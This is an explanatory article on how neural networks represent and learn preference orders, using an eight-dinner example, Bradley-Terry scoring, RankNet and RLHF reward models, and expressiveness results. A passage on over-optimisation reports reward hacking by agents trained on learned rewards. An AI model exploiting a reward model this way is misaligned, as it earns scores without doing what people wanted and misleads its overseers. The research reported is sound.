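# Neural networks as preference models: what orderings they can represent and what limits learning from human choices

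## What does it mean for a neural network to represent preferences?

A preference model predicts which of several options a person would rather have. It can be a short formula written by an economist or a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, in this case records of what people picked. Such networks have ranked web search results, and developers of language models use them to train chatbots.

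A network can "represent" someone's preferences in several senses, which are easiest to tell apart in an example small enough to write out in full.

### Eight dinners

Suppose a dinner has only three attributes: whether it contains meat, whether it is spicy, and whether it is home-cooked or a takeaway. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible dinners. We can write each one as three digits, in the order meat, spicy, home-cooked, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, 110 is a spicy takeaway with meat, and 011 is a spicy home-cooked dinner without meat.

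Suppose we ask a diner, for every pair of dinners A and B, whether A is at least as good as B. Her answers form her *preference relation*. The relation is *complete* if, for every pair, she judges at least one dinner to be at least as good as the other. If she judges each to be at least as good as the other, they tie. The relation is *transitive* if, whenever she judges A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she also judges A at least as good as C. A relation with both properties is a *preference order*, a ranking from best to worst with ties allowed. The encyclopedia entry *Learning from preferences* uses "preference relation" only for transitive relations, which leaves no name for the answers of a diner who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

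Eight dinners make 28 pairs, so a diner who never declares a tie can fill in her list of pairwise preferences in 2^28 ways, about 268 million. Only 40,320 of those lists are orders. The rest all contain a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

A *utility function* gives each dinner a number, with higher numbers for preferred dinners and equal numbers for ties. Any preference order over the eight dinners has one, because we can give the worst dinner 1, the next worst 2, and so on. The sizes of the numbers don't affect the order, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 20, 300 represent the same order.

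We can't observe the diner's full list, so a network learns from *choice data*, records of which dinner she took from a pair or a longer menu. These records are easy to collect but contain little information. *Learning to Order Things*, written by Cohen, Schapire and Singer in the late 1990s, gives the example of someone who opens the third email in her inbox first. Her click suggests that the third message should have been ranked above the others, but it doesn't show that the message was urgent, or how urgent. Similarly, a pick from a menu of five dinners yields four comparisons, the chosen dinner against each of the rest, but no measure of how much better it was.

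### Three kinds of network

A *scalar scorer* takes the three digits that describe one dinner and outputs one number. To compare two dinners, we run the network on each and see which number is higher, so eight runs are enough to compare all 28 pairs. Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024) point out in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* that the resulting preferences are always comparable and transitive, whatever the data looked like, because numbers are.

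A *pairwise model* reads two dinners together, as six digits, and outputs the probability that the diner prefers the first. Its outputs aren't guaranteed to be transitive, or even consistent when the dinners are swapped. For example, a network might put 70% on A when A comes first and 60% on B when B comes first. Hüllermeier and Słowiński suggest a simple fix for the second problem: run the network in both orders and use the difference between the outputs. They know of no such easy fix for transitivity, but note that one may not be desirable, since people and animals do sometimes choose in cycles. To get a ranking from the pairwise outputs, one can add up each dinner's predicted wins and sort by the total, or look for the ranking that agrees best with all the outputs. Cohen and colleagues proved that finding the best ranking is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly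 for every long list, so they used fast approximations.

A *set-dependent model* takes the whole menu as input and outputs, say, a probability for each dinner, so its output for one dinner can depend on the others. For example, a diner might choose 001 when the only alternative is 101, but switch to 101 once 111 joins the menu. A set-dependent model can reproduce this switch, but a scalar scorer cannot, because its scores for 001 and 101 stay the same when 111 is added.

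### From choices to scores

People are also inconsistent in a more ordinary way. The same diner may pick 011 on Monday and 110 on Friday, and no fixed ranking fits both records. The usual remedy is to predict probabilities, and the usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952. Write s(A) for the score of dinner A. The model is the assumption that

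P(A chosen over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between two dinners' scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every dinner's score doesn't change the predictions. Doubling every score does change them, though the ranking stays the same. The scores therefore encode how reliably the diner picks the better dinner, which a utility function that only ranks the dinners does not.

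The formula also gives probabilities for pairs that nobody has compared. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) worked out how the probabilities combine. If the diner takes A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, their formula gives a 69% probability of taking A over C, though real diners' choices may differ.

To train a scorer one needs a measure of how badly its current scores fit the records. For a record in which the diner took A and left B, that measure, the loss, is

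loss = −log σ(s(A) − s(B)).

The loss for one record is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what she did. If that probability was close to 1, the loss is close to 0. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the total loss over all records.

One step with numbers shows the mechanics. Take the simplest possible scorer, with one weight per attribute:

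score = 0.8 × meat + 0.3 × spicy + 0.4 × home-cooked.

The starting weights are arbitrary. Now the diner chooses 011 over 110. The network scores these dinners at 0.7 and 1.1, a gap of −0.4, so it gave her choice a probability of only 0.40, and the loss is 0.91. Differentiating the loss shows how to adjust the weights. Each weight changes by the product of a step size (0.5, say), the probability the network gave the rejected dinner (0.60), and the chosen dinner's value on that attribute minus the rejected dinner's. The chosen dinner lacks meat and the rejected one has it, so the meat weight drops by 0.3, to 0.5. The home-cooking weight rises by 0.3, to 0.7. Both dinners were spicy, so the comparison gives no information about spice, and that weight doesn't change. The probability of her choice is now 0.55, and the loss has fallen to 0.60.

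| Dinner | Meat | Spicy | Home-cooked | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | yes | no | no | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 001 | no | no | yes | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 010 | no | yes | no | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 000 | no | no | no | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The diner gave one answer, and the step reversed three of the network's 28 predictions. Besides the reversal for the pair she judged, 011 and 001 now both rank above 100, a mild meat takeaway that she has never compared with anything. All eight dinners share the same three weights, so learning from one pair also changes the network's predictions about others, rightly or wrongly.

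### Backgammon, web search, chatbots

Gerald Tesauro had the central idea at IBM in the late 1980s, while teaching networks to play backgammon. An earlier network of his had learned from numerical scores for single moves. *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* argued that experts choose between moves rather than think in absolute scores, and Tesauro thought the same held for choices from foreign policy to "what to have for dinner". So he recorded his own picks in 400 games and trained networks on pairs of positions. To rule out contradictions, he built each network from two mirror-image halves, each of which reduced one position to a single number. The network therefore learned from pairs but scored positions singly. On the largest and hardest class of positions, agreement with his own moves rose from 58% to 65%, with about 300 weights instead of 8,000, though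 the comparison isn't clean because the new network also used a different encoding of the board. In 2005, Burges and colleagues at Microsoft applied the same design to web search with RankNet, which they tested on 17,004 queries with up to 1,000 documents each. They scored documents singly because running a network on every pair would have been too slow. According to Microsoft's *RankNet*, a retrospective Burges wrote a decade later, training took a couple of hours on one machine, while the system it replaced took several days on a cluster. Microsoft later moved to ensembles of decision trees.

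The next step was to use the scores to train another system. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted simulated robots and game-playing agents to learn tasks whose reward is hard to write down, such as a backflip. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better one. From these marks a network learned to assign a reward to each moment, and a clip's total reward served as s(A) in the Bradley-Terry formula. They also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Meanwhile the agent learned by trial and error to collect as much predicted reward as it could. About an hour of human feedback was enough for the backflip. A preference network used this way is called a *reward model*. Developers of language models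 adopted the method, replacing clips with written responses, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, credit InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, with showing how much the method could do.

The survey by Raheja and Pochhi, two independent researchers, describes a standard pipeline with three steps. Developers fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations, train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, and then adjust the language model to earn a higher reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. By their account, this approach underlies GPT-4, Claude and other leading models. There are now many alternatives. The best known, direct preference optimisation, has no separate reward model. It scores a response by roughly how much more probable it has become under the language model than it was under the starting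 model. That score goes into the same Bradley-Terry loss, so the language model also serves as a scalar reward model.

### Expressing an order, learning it, optimising for it

In the weakest sense, a network can represent the diner's preferences if some setting of its weights would reproduce her answers. The network's *expressiveness* is the set of preference relations for which such a setting exists. The three-weight scorer above is not very expressive. It applies the same spice weight to every dinner, so no setting fits a diner who likes spice with meat and dislikes it without meat.

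A network that can represent an ordering won't necessarily learn it from examples. Burges and colleagues tested this by using a network with random weights and ten hidden units (the intermediate nodes between input and output) in place of a human judge to rank artificial items. They then trained a second network of the same design, so some setting of its weights would reproduce the ranking exactly. The second network fitted 1,000 training items, or 20,382 pairs, without error, but the version that did best on held-out validation data still got 10% of new pairs wrong. More data helped, as long as the model had enough capacity to use it. With 100 training items, a network with five hidden units and a linear scorer both ordered about 82% of new pairs correctly. With 12,500 items, the linear scorer had levelled off at 90%, while the five-unit network had reached 98%.

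A score that predicts choices well may still be a poor target for optimisation. When a program searches for whatever scores highest, errors that hardly mattered for prediction can decide the outcome. The top dinner in the table is 111, which scores 1.5 both before and after the training step, although the diner has never expressed a view on it. Its score comes from the arbitrary starting weights, because the step lowered the weight on meat by exactly as much as it raised the weight on home cooking. A meal planner that maximised the score would serve 111 every night. Christiano and colleagues found that they could keep their agents from exploiting such weaknesses by collecting new comparisons while the agents trained. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on learned rewards in nine games for *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, and still reported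 cases of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high predicted reward without doing what people wanted. Pushing a learned score so far that the quality it is meant to measure falls is called *over-optimisation*.

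## Which preference orders can a network express by scoring each option?

A network that gives each option a single score is computing a utility function, so it can express only preferences that a utility function can represent. It must also be flexible enough to compute that function. Neither requirement rules out any preference order on a finite list of options, because every such order has a utility function and some network with one hidden layer reproduces it exactly. Continuous attributes and incomparable options do cause failures, and even on a finite list, an arbitrary order can take too many weights to represent in practice and too many human answers to learn.

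### Any order on a finite list

Numbering the eight dinners from worst to best gives a utility function only if the diner's answers fit into a single ranking. To prove that they do, we can count how many dinners each dinner is at least as good as, including itself. Suppose the diner judges A at least as good as B. By transitivity, A is also at least as good as every dinner that B is at least as good as, so A's count is at least as high as B's. If A is strictly better, A's count is higher, because it includes A and B's doesn't. Completeness guarantees that she has compared every pair, so the counts rank the dinners exactly as she does. The same argument works for any finite list.

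Some orders are easy for a network to reproduce. Take a diner who puts meat before everything else, then spice, then home cooking. Her order is *lexicographic*: as with words in a dictionary, the first difference decides. The scorer

score = 4 × meat + 2 × spicy + 1 × home-cooked

expresses it without a hidden layer. Dinner 111 gets 7, 110 gets 6, and so on down to 0 for 000. Because 4 is more than 2 + 1, spice and home cooking together can't make up for missing meat. Each further attribute doubles the largest weight, so precision eventually runs out. Many networks store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. With nine attributes the scores 508 and 509 round to the same number in that format.

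No setting of the three weights fits the diner who likes spice with meat and dislikes it without, but a hidden layer solves this. Many networks use hidden units that compute max(0, z), so they pass on positive inputs and output 0 otherwise. The unit

h = max(0, meat + spicy − 1)

outputs 1 for a dinner with both attributes and 0 for any other. If the score is 2h − spicy, adding spice raises the score of a meat dinner by 1 and lowers the score of a meatless one by 1.

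The same method works for every combination of attributes. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with one number per combination. For the dinners, that means three numbers for single attributes, three for pairs and one for all three together. A dinner's score is the sum of the numbers for every combination it contains. We can match any table of scores by working up from the simplest dinners. First we shift all the scores so that 000 gets 0. The score of 100 is then the number for meat, and the score of 010 is the number for spice. If we subtract both from the score of 110, the remainder is the number for meat and spice together. Each step has one unknown, so we can always solve for it.

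In a network, a combination of k attributes takes one hidden unit, which adds up the k attributes, subtracts k − 1 and applies max(0, z). Seven hidden units are therefore enough for every order on eight dinners, and 2^n − 1 are enough for n yes/no attributes. Many orders need far fewer. Gilbert and colleagues give an example with four items, each welcome alone, three of which clash when they come together. The general model would use 15 numbers for the 16 possible sets, but five are enough: one per item and a large penalty for the clashing trio. (The values printed in the paper tie a few sets that the order separates. Values of 10, 12, 13 and 14 for the items and −49 for the trio reproduce the order exactly.)

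### Continuous attributes

Price and cooking time vary continuously, so we can't list all possible dinners and fit them one by one. The standard answer is a 1954 theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu. Besides completeness and transitivity, it assumes that preferences are *continuous*: if A is strictly better than B, then every option close enough to A is strictly better than every option close enough to B. According to the theorem as stated in *GLISp-r* (2022), a paper on optimising from pairwise comparisons, such preferences over any non-empty set of points in n-dimensional space have a continuous utility function.

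Lecture slides from Columbia University prove a simpler version, which does not establish that the utility function is continuous. We can put the options with rational coordinates in an endless list and score them one at a time. Each new option gets the same score as any option it ties with, or otherwise a number between the scores of its nearest neighbours in the order so far. Such a number always exists because there are infinitely many numbers between any two. Every remaining option x then gets the smallest number that is at least as high as the score of every listed option no better than x. If x is strictly better than y and the set of options has no gaps, continuity of the preferences ensures that two listed options, one better than the other, lie between them, so x scores higher than y.

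The network must still output these numbers. George Cybenko and Kurt Hornik proved versions of the *universal approximation theorem* around 1990. *Representing Random Utility Choice Models with Neural Networks* (2022) uses a version for networks with one hidden layer, whose units apply a continuous, bounded and non-constant function. With enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired on a compact set of inputs, which in n-dimensional space means a closed and bounded set. A later result by Kidger and Lyons covers networks with limited width but many layers. The set of feasible dinners need not have a regular shape, because a continuous utility function on a compact set extends continuously to the whole space, as *A unified surrogate-based scheme for black-box and preference-based optimization* (2022) notes.

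Together the two theorems give a network whose score s is within some small error e of the utility u for every option. This preserves most of the order but not necessarily all of it. If u(A) exceeds u(B) by more than 2e, then

s(A) ≥ u(A) − e > u(B) + e ≥ s(B),

and the network ranks A above B. It may reverse pairs with a smaller gap, and it will usually break exact ties. Suppose utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 and e is 0.01. Then about 4% of all pairs are close enough to be at risk. On a finite list there is a smallest gap between unequal utilities, so an e below half that gap preserves every strict preference.

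Which pairs the network might misorder depends on the choice of utility function. Options with utilities 0.1 and 0.2 are 0.1 apart, but cubing all the utilities shrinks the gap to 0.007 without changing the order. The Bradley-Terry model offers a natural scale, on which an error of 0.1 in each score can reverse only pairs with gaps up to 0.2. The diner herself picks the better option in such pairs at most 55% of the time.

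A bound on the error also limits the utility lost by choosing the option with the highest score. If a meal planner's scores are all within e of the true utilities, the dinner with the highest score has a utility at most 2e below that of the best dinner. But this requires the bound to hold for every dinner, and training measures errors only on a sample of comparisons. The theorems also don't give the number of hidden units needed to achieve a given error.

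### A priority that no score can express

If we drop the continuity assumption, some orders have no utility function. Suppose each dinner has a safety level x and a taste level y, each of which can be any number from 0 to 1. A diner with a severe allergy always chooses the safer dinner and considers taste only when two dinners are equally safe. Her preferences are complete and transitive but not continuous, because she prefers a tasty dinner to an equally safe bland one, yet even the slightest increase in the bland dinner's safety reverses that preference.

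Suppose she had a utility function u. At every safety level x, the tastiest dinner would score higher than the blandest, so we could choose a fraction between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). At a higher safety level x′, even the blandest dinner would score higher than the tastiest one at x, so the fraction for x′ would be larger. Each safety level would therefore have its own fraction. Since all fractions can be put in a single endless list, the safety levels could be listed too. But the safety levels are the real numbers between 0 and 1, and Georg Cantor proved in the 19th century that these can't be listed. So the utility function can't exist, and no scalar scorer of any size can express her order.

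*Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) restates Debreu's condition for uncountable sets of options. A utility function exists if and only if some countable set of options is *order dense*, meaning that one of them lies between any two other options of different quality. The allergic diner's order violates this because only dinners with safety level x lie between (x, 0) and (x, 1), so the countable set would have to include a dinner from every level. Textbooks have overlooked the problem. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticised Fama and Miller for asserting that comparability and transitivity are enough, noting that they aren't enough even when options differ in only one quantity.

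The impossibility proof relies on infinitely precise safety levels. Any preference order over a countable set of options has a utility function, and a computer can store only finitely many numbers. If safety comes in steps of 0.1, the score x + 0.09y expresses the diner's order exactly, because the largest difference in taste can't outweigh one step of safety. The weights 4, 2 and 1 work the same way.

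With finer steps, the weight on taste has to shrink, and eventually one has to accept some errors. Scoring by x alone never puts a less safe dinner first, but it leaves equally safe dinners tied. Scoring by x + dy, with a small positive d, settles those ties correctly, but it puts the less safe dinner first when that dinner is only slightly less safe and much tastier. If both levels are uniformly random, the tastes of two dinners differ by 1/3 on average, so taste can outweigh a safety gap of up to about d/3. The chance that two random safety levels are within d/3 of each other is about 2d/3. In half of those cases the safer dinner is also the tastier one, so the error rate is about d/3. (The exact figure is d/3 − d²/12.) With d = 0.01, that is about one pair in 300.

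The score predicts her choices very well, but every error puts a less safe dinner first, so whether it is acceptable depends on what it is for. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, want strict priorities for AI systems, so that an instruction to shut down outranks any gain from finishing a task. They use several utilities in sequence, and each later one decides only when all the earlier ones tie. But a trained network's scores almost never tie exactly, so the later utilities would rarely affect the choice. Rounding the first score to a fixed grid would create ties. Treating any two close scores as tied is riskier because it can produce cycles in the preferences.

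### Options the diner can't compare

A diner may also be unable to say which of two dinners is better, which is different from a tie. Suppose she can't choose between a spicy takeaway with meat and a mild home-cooked dinner without it. If they were tied, she would prefer the takeaway once it came with a free dessert she likes. If they are incomparable, she may still be unable to choose. Her preference relation is then incomplete, and no single score represents it because any two numbers are comparable. A score can still preserve all her preferences, but it will add others that she doesn't have.

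The usual training data don't record incomparability. Benavoli and colleagues point out that annotators who compare chatbot answers generally have to pick one. Someone who finds two answers incomparable may pick differently on different days, which looks like error. If she picks each answer half the time, a Bradley-Terry scorer would give them equal scores, just as it would for a tie. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) instead lets people answer "incomparable". It distinguishes incomparability due to missing information, an unclear question or irrationality from incomparability due to a real conflict between objectives. For the second kind, it follows a 1962 proposal by the economist Robert Aumann and gives each option several utilities, one per objective. A learned function then predicts the person's answer from the differences between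 the two options' utilities.

With several scores, we can count A as at least as good as B when A is at least as high on every score. N scores are enough to represent any transitive relation on a finite list of N options. Use one score for each dinner C, and let a dinner's score be 1 if it is at least as good as C and 0 otherwise. If A is at least as good as B, transitivity makes A at least as high on every score. If A is not at least as good as B, then on the score for B, A gets 0 and B gets 1. For infinite sets, even a countably infinite list of scores may not be enough. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) shows that such a list exists exactly when the relation consists of the comparisons on which a countable collection of rankings all agree, with each ranking satisfying a density condition like Debreu's.

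Using more scores leaves more pairs of options undecided. If the scores are unrelated, two random options are comparable about half the time with two scores but only one time in 16 with five. A planner that may act only when all the scores agree would get little guidance with many scores.

Another remedy keeps one score per option but lets A beat B only if A's score is higher by at least a threshold δ. Ceberio and Kreinovich, in *A Modification of Backpropagation Enables Neural Networks to Learn Preferences*, train a scorer to separate chosen from rejected options by such a margin, because people may not notice smaller differences. With δ = 1 and scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the third option beats the first, but the second neither beats nor loses to either of them. A more flexible version gives each option an interval of scores and lets A beat B only if A's whole interval lies above B's. Because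 the intervals can differ in width, this version suits a diner who has a clear idea of some dinners and only a vague idea of others.

Neither multiple scores nor intervals can represent every preference order that the other can. Suppose A beats B, C beats D, and no other pair is comparable. Two scores can represent this if one option beats another only when it is higher on both. A, B, C and D get 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the first score and 2, 1, 4 and 3 on the second. Intervals can't represent it, because A's interval would have to lie entirely above B's and C's entirely above D's, and whichever of A and C had the higher lower end would then beat both B and D. Bogart, Rabinovitch and Trotter proved in the 1970s that no fixed number of scores can represent every order that intervals can.

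### How much does an arbitrary order cost?

The construction with 2^n − 1 hidden units grows exponentially with n, and so must any other design that can express every order. With n yes/no attributes, there are 2^n options and (2^n)! strict orders. A network with P weights, each stored in 16 bits, has at most 2^(16P) different settings, and each setting gives at most one strict order. To express every strict order, the network's weights must therefore total at least log₂((2^n)!) bits.

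| Yes/no attributes | Options | Bits for an arbitrary strict order | Minimum number of 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 15.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8,769 | 549 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 19.5 million | 1.2 million |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 30.7 billion | 1.9 billion |

For 20 attributes, the obstacle is people's time rather than storage, since a million weights take little memory. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, note that a yes/no answer provides at most one bit about a ranking, so the third column is also the minimum number of answers needed in the worst case. A diner who gave one answer every five seconds would need about 12 hours for 10 attributes and about three years without a break for 20.

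A standard sorting method comes close to this minimum because it chooses each pair based on earlier answers. If the pairs are chosen at random, almost all of them are needed to recover the full ranking. Two dinners that are next to each other in the diner's ranking compare the same way with every other dinner, so only a direct comparison shows which is better. A ranking of 1,024 dinners has 1,023 such neighbouring pairs among 523,776 possible pairs, and the random sample has to include all 1,023.

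An approximately correct order takes fewer answers than an exact one. Suppose 15 benchmark dinners happen to divide the diner's ranking into 16 equal bands. Four answers place any other dinner in its band, so about 4,100 answers sort all 1,024 dinners into bands. The order remains unknown only for pairs within the same band, which are about 6% of all pairs, and guessing gets half of those right.

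In *Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026), a recommender shows a complete ranking of N restaurants and the user points out one pair in the wrong order. Even with this feedback, the number of rounds needed still grows in proportion to N log N. The paper's method treats every possible ranking as an equal-sized region of a cube and proposes the ranking at the centre of gravity of the part that remains. Each correction removes at least 1/e (about 37%) of the remaining volume, so the recommender makes at most 23 wrong proposals for eight restaurants. Noisy feedback is harder to use when the recommender must propose a genuine ranking. Each mistaken correction can then add a number of rounds proportional to N, whereas it would add only a constant number if the recommender could predict each pair separately, even when those predictions form cycles.

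### Fixed features and trained features

A few attributes usually explain most real preferences. Jamieson and Nowak observe that this is why an optician can find the right lens among millions of prescriptions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times. A network can build in this structure through its *features*, the numbers its earlier layers compute from an option before the last layer combines them into a score. Suppose the developers fix d features in advance and train only the last layer, which takes a weighted sum. How many orders can such a scorer express?

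Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted them. He imagined an art judge who ranks paintings by a weighted average of d attributes. Each possible set of weights is a point in d-dimensional space. For any two paintings, the weights that make them tie form a flat sheet through that space, and the sheets for all pairs cut it into cells. Within a cell the ranking stays the same, so the number of cells is the number of rankings. When an (N + 1)th painting arrives, it brings N new sheets, one for each painting already there. Write Q(N, d) for the number of rankings of N paintings. Each new sheet adds Q(N, d − 1) cells, so

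Q(N + 1, d) = Q(N, d) + N × Q(N, d − 1).

The count starts from Q(2, d) = 2 and Q(N, 1) = 2. It assumes that the attribute values have no special alignments, such as parallel lines between different pairs of paintings. For four paintings with two attributes, it gives 12 of the 24 possible rankings, and for eight options with three features, it gives 646 of 40,320. For a fixed d, the count grows roughly as N^(2(d − 1)), much more slowly than N!. With 1,024 options and 20 features, it gives about 2^305 of the roughly 2^8,769 possible rankings. A linear last layer needs at least N − 1 features to express every ranking.

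The eight dinners sit at the corners of a cube, which is full of parallel lines, so the three-weight scorer does even worse than 646. Each weight can be positive or negative, which gives eight cases. The weights can come in six orders of strength, and the strongest may or may not outweigh the other two combined. That makes 8 × 6 × 2 = 96 strict orders. Cover's argument also applies to fixed nonlinear features, and adding the combinations from Gilbert and colleagues' model changes the count dramatically:

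| Features | Number of weights | Strict orders of the eight dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Three single attributes | 3 | 96 |
| Single attributes and pairs | 6 | 24,192 |
| Single attributes, pairs and the triple | 7 | 40,320 |

With single attributes and pairs, the scores of 111, 100, 010 and 001 always add up to the same total as the other four scores. This rules out, for example, any order that ranks those four dinners above the other four. Adding the seventh feature removes the restriction, and seven is also Cover's minimum for eight options.

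Jamieson and Nowak studied a related model in which a person has an ideal point among the options and prefers whatever is closer to it. If N options lie in d dimensions, the number of possible rankings grows as N^(2d). Because so few rankings are possible, a method that skips questions whose answers follow from earlier ones needs, on average, a number of answers proportional to d log N. Asking about random pairs is still inefficient. In three dimensions, comparing a random half of all pairs has at most about a one-in-eight chance of determining the ranking.

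These limits hold because the features, or the positions of the options, stay the same whatever the person prefers. Making more parts adjustable allows more orders. Alon, Defant and colleagues (2023), in *Ordering Candidates via Vantage Points*, rank options by their total distance to k movable points instead of one, and in two or more dimensions the maximum number of rankings grows as N^(2dk). Each movable coordinate adds 2 to the exponent. If training adjusts all layers, no limit based on d alone remains, because the earlier layers could compute the whole utility function as a single feature, which the last layer would pass on. The total number of weights and their precision still limit the network, as in the counting argument above.

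The difference matters for reward models, in which a pretrained language model often computes the features and a small *head* turns them into a score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, point out that even a nonlinear head must give two responses the same score if their features are identical. In their example, people prefer one response to another two-thirds of the time, but the features merge the two, so the model can only predict 50%. On synthetic data and on comparisons of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the error from merged responses fell as they added dimensions to the features. Training the features together with the head could also separate such responses, but they show that a round of joint training isn't guaranteed to reduce this error.

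## How do networks compare with other ways of representing preferences when both must learn?

Most older formalisms for representing preference orders use explicit rules or short sums. Anyone learning a person's preferences has to pick a formalism before knowing what those preferences look like. In *The Role of Model Selection in Preference Learning*, Huelsman and Truszczynski (2021) therefore asked how "universal" each formalism is, meaning how well it learns the preferences of agents with a broad range of orders. They compared lexicographic models, preference formulas, sets of ranked formulas, and neural networks. Ranked formulas and networks both showed good potential as general representations, for single agents and for the consensus of a group. This supports networks as a default when we know little about the agent, but it doesn't show that they beat explicit rules, because ranked formulas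 also did well.

### One diner in four formalisms

A diner might care most about having meat and next about spice, which she likes with meat and dislikes without it. She prefers home cooking, but it matters only between dinners that match on meat and spice. If three digits record meat, spice and home cooking in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, her ranking from best to worst is 111, 110, 101, 100, 001, 000, 011, 010.

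A *lexicographic tree* fixes the sequence in which we compare attributes. We compare meat first, at the top of the tree, and if only one of the two dinners has it, that dinner wins. If both have meat, we follow one branch to a node where spicy beats mild. If neither does, we follow the other branch, where mild beats spicy. If the dinners are still tied, we compare whether they are home-cooked. In *Learning various classes of models of lexicographic orderings*, Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues also let the sequence differ between branches. For example, a computer buyer may care more about colour than about the disc drive when choosing a laptop, but more about the disc drive when choosing a desktop. A condition may refer only to attributes higher up the tree. Otherwise two options could differ in the attribute the condition depends on, which would leave some pairs undecided and could create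 cycles.

A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, is a diagram of rules, not a neural network. Each rule covers a change in one attribute while everything else stays the same. Our diner needs three rules: meat is better than no meat, spicy is better with meat but worse without, and home-cooked is better than takeaway. One dinner beats another if a chain of such improvements leads up to it. For example, 100 beats 010 because we can first remove the spice and then add meat. Chains settle 22 of the 28 pairs of dinners. They don't settle 110 against 101, because the first is spicy, the second is home-cooked, and the rules don't determine which matters more.

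Allen notes in *Making CP-Nets (More) Useful* that such rules often describe human preferences compactly. But with many attributes, finding out whether a chain exists can be computationally hard. Huelsman and Truszczynski propose in *A lexicographic strategy for approximating dominance in CP-nets* to replace CP-nets with models that are equally intuitive and easier to compute with.

In its simplest form, a *preference formula* is a logical condition that each dinner either meets or fails. One formula sorts the dinners into only two groups, so we need several and a ranking of their importance. For our diner, three are enough: "it has meat", then "it is spicy exactly when it has meat", then "it is home-cooked". Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues (2004), in *Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation*, analyse several ways to combine such goals:

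- Under the *leximin* rule, we count how many goals each dinner meets at the top rank and go down a rank only if the counts are equal. This gives exactly her order.
- Under the *best-out* rule, only the most important goal that a dinner fails matters. All four meatless dinners then tie, because they all fail the first goal.
- With *penalties*, each failed goal costs a dinner some points. Penalties of 4, 2 and 1 give her order again. With 4, 3 and 2, failing both lesser goals would cost more than failing the first, so 001 would overtake 100.

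An *additive utility decomposition* splits the score into parts that each depend on only a few attributes. With one part per attribute, we get the three-weight scorer from earlier, which can't make spice good in one dinner and bad in another. But one part can depend on both meat and spice. It gives 6 points to a spicy dinner with meat, 4 to a mild one with meat, 2 to a mild one without and 0 to a spicy one without. Home cooking adds 1 point. The totals rank the dinners in her order, from 7 for 111 down to 0 for 010.

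A network computes the same totals with the hidden unit h from earlier, which outputs 1 only for a spicy dinner with meat:

score = 2 + 2 × meat − 2 × spicy + 4h + home-cooked.

We also get these numbers by subtracting the penalties of 4, 2 and 1 from 7, so the penalties, the decomposition and the network all describe the same utility function for this diner. They differ in what a learner has to find, which is three formulas for the penalties, a grouping of attributes for the decomposition and a set of weights for the network.

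### What each formalism can express

*Relating Preference Languages By Their Expressive Power* (Huelsman and Truszczynski, 2022) compares formalisms by which orders each can express. One formalism *subsumes* another if it can express every order the other can. With eight dinners, we can check some cases by counting.

If importance and tastes are both fixed, there are 48 lexicographic orders, because the attributes can be ranked in six ways and either value of each attribute can be the better one. The three-weight scorer can represent all 48, along with 48 other orders. An order is lexicographic when the largest weight exceeds the other two combined. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* gives the exact conditions for attributes with any number of discrete values.

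Trees with conditional tastes and conditional importance can express 1,536 orders, including the same 48. But trees and three weights can each express orders that the other can't. Three weights can't express the order given by our diner's tree. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 put the four dinners with at least two of the attributes on top, which no tree can do, because a tree's first attribute always separates its top four dinners from its bottom four.

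A scorer can't express every tree, even with an added number for each pair of attributes. Suppose a diner wants home cooking when meat and spice are both present or both absent, and a takeaway otherwise. A tree with home cooking at the bottom can represent this preference, but numbers for single attributes and pairs can't. The scalar network with seven hidden units described earlier can, and it can represent every ordering that these formalisms can.

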